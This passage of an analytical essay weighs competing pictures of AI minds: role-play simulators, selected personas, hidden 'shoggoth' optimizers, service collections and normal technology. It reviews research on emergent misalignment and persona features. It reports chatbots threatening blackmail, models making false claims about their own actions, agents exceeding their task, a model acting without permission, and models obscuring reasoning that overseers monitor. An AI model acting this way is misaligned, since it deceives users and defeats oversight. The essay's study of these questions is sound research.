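Language models fit neither picture neatly. People wrote nearly all the text that a base model learns from, so the model can reproduce a doctor's caution, a con man's patter or a tired programmer's bad temper. But models learn language differently from people. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes human language as growing out of living with a body among other speakers in a shared world. A language model has no body, and it begins by learning to predict text.

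In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, compared language models to ghosts rather than animals. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has built so much into its brain. A model starts by imitating documents, and Karpathy describes it as an imperfect copy of humanity distilled from what people have written, with some further training on top. He left open whether that further training would make models more or less like animals. The comparison explains why a model can write movingly about hunger without ever having needed food, but we can't use it to predict what a model will do when someone gives it a laboratory to run.

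### Four meanings of "alien"

People who call AI alien may mean at least four different things. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the meanings in a similar way, though it combines two separate ones, a system's strange origin and its uneven abilities.

Suppose an AI is working on the nerve disease. It has an alien origin if it came about through a process unlike human evolution and upbringing, as every current model did. It has alien motives if it wants something no human would want. It has alien ideas if it proposes a treatment that no research group would have thought of but that biologists understand once they see it. It has alien concepts if it sorts patients into two groups by a distinction people have no way to express, so that even a completely honest explanation would leave the doctors puzzled.

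The last two are easy to confuse. Pierucci and colleagues take the idea of an "alien space of science" from Artiles and colleagues, who use it for research directions that make sense but that existing scientists are unlikely to come up with. A direction is no longer alien in this sense once somebody has written it down.

An alien origin doesn't imply alien motives, ideas or concepts. A forged banknote comes from a different press than a real one, but the forger tries to make the two indistinguishable. Similarly, training a model to predict human text rewards it for matching what people write, whatever goes on inside. But a forger copies only the features that people check, and a forgery may look quite different under ultraviolet light. Researchers have to find out separately how far the model resembles people in each of these respects.

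### Simulators and role-play

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of a base model as a simulator. To predict human text well, a model has to predict people who want very different things, so the same model can continue a saint's diary or a smuggler's plans. janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to everything that moves. A character in the model's text may plot to take over a city, but the model will still write that character's defeat if the story seems to be heading that way.

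In the optimizer picture, the system that does the computing also has the goal. With a simulator, the goals belong to the characters it simulates, who may appear for only a page of text.

Shanahan and colleagues developed this into an account of chatbots. In twenty questions, a person answering picks an object at the start, but a chatbot need not. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the guesser has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object. They think a chatbot's character works in the same way, more like an actor's improvisation than a part studied in advance. At any moment, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

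This explains some bizarre behaviour without assuming a hidden personality. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for one. Rejected lovers and AI systems that fight for survival are common characters in fiction, so a model is more likely to play one when a conversation starts to resemble such a story. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice for a user to uncover.

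In "Role play with large language models", Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds grant that the difference between playing a blackmailer and being one matters less once the chatbot can send email. Their account mainly concerns base models, and developers have since added much more training. Models that reason at length before they answer can also choose an object in a game of twenty questions, or a plan, and keep to it.

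### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the account to finished assistants. By learning to predict text, a model learns to simulate many personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters and earlier AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, which the paper calls the Assistant. A user of Anthropic's Claude is mostly dealing with this character, and the character's traits are the best guide to what the system will do.

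On this view, it can be a mistake to attribute human psychology to the network but reasonable to attribute it to the Assistant, just as a reader can sensibly discuss what Hamlet wants without thinking the page wants anything.

The theory explains several odd claims by AI models. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. No developer would reward such claims, but they are natural for a character based largely on humans. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that any of Claude's training encouraged an interest in paperclips. The model probably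 drew on what people write about dangerous AI and gave the goal that such a character would have.

There is also evidence from inside the networks. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how close they are to their usual assistant character. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans, so later training did not create it. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that developers have only loosely tethered models to this character, and emotional conversations can move a model away from it.

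The theory is harder to test than these examples suggest. Models also make mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as insisting that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the network, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a convincing chemist. That is plausible, but if we count human-like behaviour as evidence for the theory and dismiss inhuman behaviour as a bug, the theory risks explaining any result. Experiments that change which characters appear in the training text are better evidence. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the text that models first learned from. The finished assistants behaved better or worse accordingly.

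### The creature behind the mask

The main rival view is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. A popular cartoon shows the network as a shoggoth holding up a mask, which represents the friendly Assistant. On this view, the network is an alien optimizer that appears to be a very smart human. It has its own goals, possibly incomprehensible ones, and plays the Assistant only because this serves them, so it might one day stop.

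Marks and colleagues contrast this with an operating-system view, in which the network has no purposes of its own and runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a program. If that view is right, making an AI safe only requires giving one character, the Assistant, good intentions.

Between the two is what they call a router, a simple mechanism that learns which character to play. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch whenever the Olympics come up to Bob, who truly doesn't know about them. In the second case the system deceives its users although none of its characters do, so a researcher who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

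Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that most goal-directed behaviour comes from personas. First, base models already contain detailed models of people pursuing goals, and training tends to adapt existing mechanisms before building new ones. Second, later training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already had. These reasons may not always hold. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess by playing against themselves, with no human characters to imitate, so training by results can create skilled goal-seeking from scratch. The more of this training developers add, the more goal-directed behaviour could come from something other than a persona. Marks and colleagues did not find that their theory predicted behaviour less well over 2025, when this kind of training grew greatly, but they think it could in future.

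Some experiments bear on the dispute without settling it. If researchers give a finished model text that isn't laid out as a conversation, it usually just continues the document, as a base model would. One might expect a shoggoth with firm goals to show them there. But in another experiment, a user describes two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it strongly dislikes, and says that a coin toss will decide between them. The user's message stops just before the result, and the model has to complete it. The model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. In experiments of this kind, the base model treated the two about equally. So the finished model's preferences affect what it writes even when it is completing a user's message.

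A shoggoth with tastes like the Assistant's would explain this, and so would the Assistant's traits leaking into everything the network writes. The second explanation is compatible with the operating-system view.

To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to look for a goal that stays the same when the character changes. They could have a model play a nurse, a pirate and a tax inspector, and also have it continue computer logs with no speaker. On the operating-system view, the goals should change with the character and mostly disappear from the logs. If the results kept favoring one outcome that no character, including the Assistant, had a reason to want, that would be strong evidence for a shoggoth. Failing to find such an outcome would be weaker evidence against one, because a shoggoth, like a schemer, might recognize the test.

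### Trained on insecure code

The most discussed evidence for personas was found by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked it about subjects unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

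Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course in a control experiment, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared.

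The control is the main reason for reading the result as evidence about character. If flawed code itself damaged the model, the reason for writing it shouldn't matter. Marks and colleagues suggest that training instead answers a question about what sort of person would write such a reply. Suppose a model initially gives a 98% probability to the Assistant being helpful and 2% to its being malicious. A helpful programmer slips a flaw into the code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. By the ordinary rules of probability, one flawed program raises the chance of malice from 2% to

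(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 51%,

and a second raises it to about 98%. If the user had asked for flawed code for a lesson, both programmers would have supplied it, and the probability would stay at 2%.

Real training doesn't follow this calculation closely. After 6,000 examples a perfect reasoner would be certain, yet Betley's model still behaved well most of the time. The code could also have come from a careless or sarcastic programmer. Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat training purely as weighing evidence about the author.

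In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect in many other settings. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each set made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous advice. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning that gave wrong answers higher scores. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect that training easily activated something already in the model. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

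To find what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature was especially active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Training the insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of good code was enough to bring its misalignment score down to 0.1%.

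In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced persona features back to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before a model is trained on bad data. He had a 14-billion-parameter model process the same replies twice, once with the speaker introduced as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. When he removed that difference throughout training on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added it to a model that hadn't been trained on bad data, they rose to as much as 45.4%.

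These results support the persona account, with two reservations. First, removing the difference also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked more than a character. Second, Nadaf did not reproduce the result of Betley's control in the model's answers. His models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in the first step of training.

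### An evil character or a local lesson

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. The further a question was from the data, the less evil the trained model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

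They then told ordinary models to act evil and found no consistent relationship with distance (the average correlation was −0.08). They argue that an evil character should be evil about everything, whereas the effects of bad training spread outward from what the model has seen. Changing the format, by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

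The hardest of their results to explain with a single toxic persona comes from comparing different kinds of bad training. They found the direction in internal activity associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, then removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's misalignment rate rose from about 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction had reduced the rate to 1.3%.

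This is good evidence against a single villain who takes over completely, but weaker evidence against personas in general. On Shanahan's account, a chatbot never fully settles on one character, and each question affects which characters are likely. A question that resembles the bad advice it was trained on could bring back the bad adviser, while a distant one brings back the usual Assistant. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that different training data could also favour different villains. Their insecure-code models talked more about control and violating privacy, and their bad-advice models more often gave users harmful advice. Li and colleagues' evil instructions are also designed to act on every question, so they are an extreme version of a persona to compare with.

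Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a trait spreads. They trained five models from different families on one subject, such as dangerous medical advice, and counted unsafe answers on that subject and on others. They converted each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The positions then fell close to a straight line,

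z(other subject) = a + b × z(training subject).

Suppose a is −1 and b is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time will give unsafe answers about home repairs 16% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the repair rate rises to about 31%. Roughly the same line fit models of different sizes from different companies. Training for longer or at a different speed mostly moved a model along the line, so developers could limit the spread this way only by weakening the behavior the model was trained on. Changing only the last few layers of the network did reduce the slope for unsafe advice. Flattery, by contrast, spread to other subjects at almost the same rate as in training, whichever layers the researchers changed.

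The regularity suggests the models share some structure, perhaps because they learned from similar human text. It also shows that "character" comes in degrees, since flattery seems to belong to the whole character while recklessness fades with distance.

The easy repairs may be less complete than they look. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues, who tried several common remedies, including further training on harmless data. The models then passed general tests but still misbehaved when a question resembled the original training. A developer who tested only everyday conversation would wrongly conclude that the villainous character was gone.

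### Pachocki's "alien mind"

In *An Alien Mind*, on September 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist described a subtler way to spoil a character than bad advice. Pachocki (2026) shares Amodei's view that developers grow AI more than they design it. The result can simulate parts of human behaviour, but nobody can fully describe how it works. Large training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

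Pachocki argues that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, we can't assume that it follows human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a person would. A different process might still produce human-like generalization, as some of the persona experiments suggest, but developers would need to show that it does.

He distinguishes goal alignment, which means trying to do what people have asked, from value alignment, which means holding to broad principles when instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unfamiliar. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, because more capable systems will keep encountering situations unlike those in their training, and they need to behave well whether or not they believe anyone is watching.

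One of the two main ways developers teach values is to score a model's actions against written principles during reinforcement learning. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. In an incident involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went beyond their task and violated values they had learned elsewhere.

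The other approach is to draw on what the model learned from human text, and Pachocki gives the persona selection model as an example. He thinks its weakness is that a good persona may not survive strong optimization for very hard goals. A model whose reasoning seems well-meaning can learn to bend that reasoning to permit whatever achieves the goal. For example, an AI under pressure to find a cure might begin with sincere concern for consent and end by concluding that the patients would surely have agreed. Pachocki believes that recent security incidents involving another company's model probably showed something like this.

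Motivated reasoning is also a human failing, and a gifted, ambitious scientist might do the same, so the behaviour he describes wouldn't by itself reveal an alien mind. But training can repeat the pressure millions of times and reinforce whichever excuses work. Eventually, the good character might remain only in the system's wording. The persona theorists allow for something like this when they say that more training by results could weaken their theory. The disagreement is therefore mainly over how much of this pressure a persona can withstand, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

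OpenAI checks mainly by reading a model's written reasoning. Developers avoid rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

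He still sees progress and describes GPT-6 Astra as much better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He argues that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend against other AI. But he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, and he calls for international coordination. OpenAI's decision later that month to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits his warning that alignment may not keep up with intelligence.

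### What AlphaZero taught the grandmasters

An AI without strange motives can still have ideas that no human has had. AlphaZero is a good case to study because it did not learn chess from human games. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried to teach people some of what it had learned.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns associated with its choice of plan. They kept those that seemed to be missing from human play and that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions illustrating the concepts behind these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and attempted new ones. All four did better after studying AlphaZero's moves.

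The study had only four players, so practice or chance could explain some of their improvement. Still, it suggests that a system with no human teachers can have ideas that people can learn. The grandmasters learned from examples rather than definitions. This is easier in chess than in most subjects because people and machines share the same board and rules. The researchers had also deliberately chosen concepts that another learner could pick up.

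### Whether models converge

If very different systems tend to converge on the same way of representing the world, their concepts may be less alien than their origins suggest. Pierucci and colleagues describe a dispute over whether this convergence occurs. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they move toward a shared statistical representation of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data.

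The usual measures of similarity between models depend on the models' size. After correcting for this, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found much weaker evidence for overall convergence, but they still found that models place the same items near each other. For example, two models might both place wolves next to dogs and violins next to cellos, but differ in how far they place animals from instruments.

Pierucci and colleagues point out that even full convergence wouldn't guarantee that people could understand the result, because two models could share a concept that humans lack. Convergence also wouldn't show that the models agree because of reality alone. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, and they may agree because of that overlap.

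### Concepts with no human equivalent

In September 2026, Pierucci and colleagues proposed looking for such concepts directly. They call them xeno-representations, meaning distinctions that a model uses but for which people have no adequate concept. If M is the set of all distinctions that a model uses and H is the set of those that people can interpret, they want to study what is left over,

X = M \ H.

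They argue that there is plenty of room for X. People can describe things only in finite strings of symbols, and there are as many of those as there are whole numbers. If a network's internal state could vary continuously, the possible ways of dividing its states into two groups would form a larger infinity, so some divisions would have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, N, but there are still 2^N ways to divide them, which for 300 states exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

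Nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and would be useless to any model. The argument therefore shows only that X could have members, much as we can't infer from the size of the space of possible minds which minds training will produce. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and leave it to experiments to find out whether trained models use any such distinctions. They offer a research programme and have not yet identified a xeno-representation.

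The familiar concepts researchers keep finding may not be typical, because most methods start with something people can already name, such as refusal or deception, and then search for it in the network. Such a search won't find a concept that nobody has named. One proposal is to look instead for a pattern that appears reliably and changes the model's behaviour when researchers alter it, but that nobody can label consistently.

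The hardest part would be showing that people cannot understand a pattern, rather than that they have not understood it yet. The concepts from AlphaZero would have looked like good candidates for patterns beyond human understanding before the grandmasters learned them. Even before this question was settled, doctors could use an unlabelled pattern as an alarm without knowing what it meant, if it reliably appeared just before an AI recommended a dangerous treatment.

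## The objection that both pictures assume a single creature

The genius and the alien optimizer are each a single being that persists over time, has its own aims and acts in the world to achieve them. Evolution made animals this way, and some critics think people have assumed the same of AI without noticing. They think a superhuman system might be no more a single being than a railway network is.

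The psychologist Steven Pinker makes part of this objection. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that despots owe their urges to natural selection in one species of primate, so we shouldn't expect the same urges in every intelligent system. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a machine with a lust for power, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off only because it can't win games once it is off. The engineer Eric Drexler's broader criticism applies to the robot too.

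### A mind-shaped slot

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes how researchers try to avoid anthropomorphism by leaving out human values and limits and modeling an AI as a rational agent that chooses whatever best serves its goals. But the rational agent began as an idealized human decision-maker. Drexler thinks the model still contains a "mind-shaped slot", and that whatever people imagine in that slot will work rather like an animal. Bostrom had asked readers to picture human minds as a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. Drexler replies that minds are themselves a tiny cluster in a larger space of intelligent systems.

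He supports this by comparing organisms with engineered systems.

| | Organisms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| How a new one begins | Birth and development | Downloading files |
| What it learns from | Its own experience | Data pooled from many sources |
| How knowledge spreads | Teaching and imitation | Copying |
| What counts as success | Reproduction | Doing the job |
| Existing continuously | Necessary | Optional |
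| Pursuing goals in the wider world | Necessary | Optional |

Current models already differ from animals in several of these ways. A company can start ten thousand copies of a chatbot and delete them all within hours, and the copies' abilities depend mostly on training that happened elsewhere. But "optional" also means that developers can choose the animal-like version, and we can't learn from Drexler's table whether they will.

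### Services without an agent

Drexler proposes thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services. Sotala (2020) defines a service as something that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. A superhuman translator would count as a service, even though it would need to know a lot about history, engineering and science.

In the nerve disease example, one service might propose drugs and another predict their side effects. A third would look for faults in the trial design, and a fourth would predict what patients and regulators would object to. People would choose among the proposals. Together the services might find a cure faster than any research institute, but none would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because its job ends when it returns an answer. Other services would develop new services, so AI could improve AI very quickly without any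 system rewriting itself. Drexler calls the collection "comprehensive AI services". The collection as a whole has general intelligence, and agents are just one of its products.

He supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that even a very intelligent system can have the goal of translating one page in the next minute on one computer. Taking over more computers would not help with that. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't rule out such systems either. An agent that acts only once can't contradict itself, so it meets the theorem's conditions without any long-term plans.

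A group of consistent agents also need not behave like one consistent agent. Suppose three services rank three drugs:

- The toxicity service prefers A to B and B to C.
- The cost service prefers B to C and C to A.
- The effectiveness service prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three services prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each service has consistent preferences, but the majority preference is circular, so no utility function can describe it. The laboratory still needs a decision, and whoever runs it may add a coordinator to make one. That decision then depends heavily on what the coordinator is trying to achieve.

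Drexler also disputes the idea that more optimization always means more danger. Engineers who optimize a racing car for speed make it useless for carrying passengers. Similarly, developers who optimize a service for a narrow task, and penalize it for using resources or causing side effects, tend to remove abilities the task doesn't need. This result depends on developers setting the right penalties, which may be easy for a service that translates text and hard for one that runs a company.

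His model leads to different warnings than the two pictures do. He expects services to interact in harmful ways that nobody intended, so often that researchers become used to dealing with it. He also worries about people using the services to do harm. In the optimizer picture, the danger may first become visible when one powerful agent no longer needs to cooperate.

### Drexler after language models

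A month after Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. In a 2023 update to the report, Drexler concludes that his general account fits what followed "quite well". Models learn and act at separate times, and developers had begun using language models to help train other language models, as he expected.

He had also imagined many specialized systems, whereas a single language model can translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He responds that general ability makes specialization easier, because developers can adapt one model to many narrow roles. But he accepts that language models significantly weaken his argument that a single general agent would be too complicated to build. He now thinks general agents are easier to build than he had expected and will probably appear, even though he sees no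 compelling use for them. He also finds it "far from reassuring" that a model which can imitate all sorts of people could readily act out the worst kind of agent.

One reader of the update argued that even if a collection of services could meet all the needs of the productive economy, a person who wants more money in the bank would pay a great deal for an agent that can earn it unsupervised. This seems right, and it weakens Drexler's case, because individual buyers may want unitary agents even though he shows that society doesn't need them.

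Drexler argues that researchers have mistaken the possibility of dangerous agents for an inevitability, and so have neglected safer ways of organizing intelligence. He has since extended this criticism to the study of AI welfare.

### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a single creature for a different reason. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* criticizes people who treat AI like a separate species. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and propose talking about capability and power instead. Power here means the ability to change one's environment.

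A crude trading program with access to a billion dollars has less capability but more power than a brilliant AI banker that can't move any money. Narayanan and Kapoor think power matters more for predicting AI's effects, and that people can control it by deciding what systems may do.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that AI affects the world only when people deploy it. Developers build a model and then turn it into a product. People have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws may have to change. Each stage can go only so fast. Nearly a year after companies released models that reason before answering, hardly anyone was using them. That changed when OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to them automatically. Air traffic control still relies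 on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that economic change will take decades even if capabilities improve rapidly. They told people who expected superintelligence soon that 2027 would look much like 2025. A self-improving AI would not change their forecast much, because it could not remove external limits by improving its own design. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many such limits, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think many of them will and should hold.

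The weak point is that an AI can use its capability to get power. The AI banker might talk a manager into giving it access to the accounts, or find a flaw in the bank's security. This makes one of their predictions especially important. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. Extra computation gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess, but they think teams of trained people with simple tools already forecast nearly as well as the available data allow.

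Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were not talking about biology, since human abilities come largely from tools, and AI can improve those abilities. That clears up the misunderstanding but makes the prediction harder to test, because if the human team can use more and more AI, a tie with the machine no longer shows that people have kept up.

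Two other replies dispute the word "normal". *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology can arrive gradually, as earlier ones did, and still be very different from them. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, and asks what they would do if machines took over that work too. Both replies show that slow adoption would tell us little about AI's eventual effects, though neither shows that adoption will be fast. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what comes after the world they describe.

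### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know, rather than to a single creature. A market price summarizes many facts about supply and demand, and a buyer can act on it without knowing any of them. Similarly, a large model summarizes a vast body of human writing and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training data.

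On this account, the chatbot's character is a storytelling device. People have always passed on information through invented characters, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. This view resembles the persona selection model, except that Farrell and colleagues don't think the character makes the system an agent.

People who imagine AI as a genius or an optimizer rarely consider questions about its effects on culture and institutions. A model trained to be right on average will do best in common situations and worst in rare ones, so widespread use might make culture more uniform. Writers and the companies that distribute their work have always fought over money, and models may make that conflict worse. Print eventually led to editors and libel laws, and banking to deposit insurance, but only because people worked to establish them.

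In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) apply the idea to government. Chinese leaders have used economic statistics to judge provincial officials, who responded by manipulating the statistics. If the leaders turn to reports written by language models, officials can fill the models' sources with flattering documents. Farrell and Shalizi expect the contest to continue in this new form, and they are uncertain who would gain. Someone who pictures the AI as a genius might instead expect it to see through the manipulation.

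They also doubt that an optimizer could replace a bureaucracy, because officials have to choose between aims that can't be measured in a common unit. American relief agencies in the 1930s, for instance, had to weigh immediate help for the unemployed against stimulating the economy. A utility function would need a number for each aim, and choosing those numbers is the political problem that people wanted the machine to solve. This is a strong objection to handing such decisions to an optimizer, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't act on badly chosen numbers.

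Their account of the technology is less convincing than their account of its effects. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that language models were no more like intelligent agents than library catalogues were, and that making them bigger wouldn't change this. But a library catalogue can't prove mathematical conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis. They could reply that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers goes well beyond summarizing text, and they always allowed that artificial agents were possible in principle. But the systems companies now sell have had that training. Farrell and Shalizi also cite the "hot mess" study to argue that scaling won't easily make models consistent, but the study's results on model size were mixed.

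### Joining the pieces together

A programming agent shows how bounded services can become something more like a creature. The software developer Simon Willison describes agents that hand parts of a job to sub-agents, each of which sees only the information for its own part. Many agents also write a plan to a file and update it as they work. Each call to the model is a bounded service that takes in text, returns text and stops. But the program around the model reads the file and calls the model again to continue the job.

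A thousand one-minute calls in a row make an agent that pursues one aim for almost 17 hours, with little except a text file lasting from one call to the next. Drexler had already written that people could combine services into complex agents, including fully general ones.

In *The Pulse #159* (January 2026), Orosz expected programmers to spend the year experimenting with long-running agents and ways to coordinate many of them. Osmani explains in *Long-running Agents* that such an agent has to plan over many dependent steps and recover from a mistake it made ten steps earlier. Proponents of the normal-technology view now acknowledge growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task without getting stuck.

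Drexler was right that a highly capable system need not exist continuously or learn from its own experience. The plan file also gives people something to inspect that an animal's brain does not, and AI helps build its successors without rewriting itself. But he was wrong to expect little demand for general agents, and the sub-agents are often copies of one general model, not the separate specialists he imagined.

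The evidence is also mixed for Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's report on Anthropic fourteen months later counts against that judgment, but not against their main claim, which is about what happens after a model exists. Their claim that an impressive model may be unreliable at work has better support. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that they and their coauthors want developers to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

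Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that keeping control of AI doesn't require solving alignment and doesn't look particularly hard. GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence for both sides. It went ahead without asking for permission, and so took some power that nobody had given it. But OpenAI noticed and kept it off the market, which is the kind of external limit they rely on. A company that held back every model that did this could lose a lot of money.

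### An anthropomorphic dilemma

The critics so far have mostly discussed how people organize and use AI. In his January 2023 essay *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma*, the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen discusses the consequences of how AI works internally. He considers the first AI that can do almost every task at least as well as someone competent at it, and he expects serious trouble whether or not that AI works internally as human minds do.

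To work as human minds do, in the sense meant here, an AI has to get its abilities from the same sources as people do. Benson-Tilsen assumes that nobody yet understands most of those sources. The AI doesn't need to enjoy walking barefoot on a beach or suffer from confirmation bias.

Suppose the AI does share them. A human brain has a fixed size and dies after some decades, while an AI could hold many more ideas at once, copy one researcher's best habits of thought to ten thousand others, and learn from projects that last longer than a lifetime. Benson-Tilsen expects ability to grow faster than the resources behind it, because ideas combine. Doubling the number of ideas from one thousand to two thousand roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 499,500 to 1,999,000. AI could then go far beyond the human level very quickly. But most pairs of ideas are worthless, and somebody has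 to test the promising ones, so useful discoveries could grow much more slowly.

If the AI doesn't share those sources, his argument has several steps:

- People understand one another largely by using their own minds as a model. A coffee cup means much the same to you as to me, so I can guess why you are reaching for one.
- This fails with a mind whose thoughts get their meaning from unfamiliar surroundings. People can only observe how it behaves and look for patterns.
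- Such patterns are shallow, and they break down when the mind starts to think in new ways.
- A mind will probably go through many such changes on the way to becoming very capable.
- Working out its mechanisms explicitly would be even harder than working out our own.

People would therefore struggle to tell what the AI was trying to do, let alone choose its aims. It might seem for years to care about patients, but its designers would not know what that concern would become once the AI began thinking about medicine in a way no human does.

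Benson-Tilsen admits that the reasoning might be wrong. People may not need to understand an AI's mechanisms if its circumstances never change much, and some kinds of behaviour, such as proof, negotiation and obeying the law, may look similar whatever produces them. Drexler's services are an attempt to use the first exception. People have a fair chance to learn how a translator behaves if it only ever translates, but they don't have that chance with an agent that spends days on an unfamiliar project.

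### Systems that are partly human-like

Benson-Tilsen himself says that resemblance comes in degrees and along many dimensions. Language models are human-like in some respects and not in others, and one might hope that this mixture avoids both problems because it is strange enough to scale slowly and familiar enough to understand.

The evidence gives little support to the first half of that hope, because rapid growth is not a problem only for human-like systems. Speed and easy copying come from running on computers, so a model has these advantages whether or not it thinks like us. Benson-Tilsen also expects fast progress in either case, but finds the reasons easier to see when the AI is human-like.

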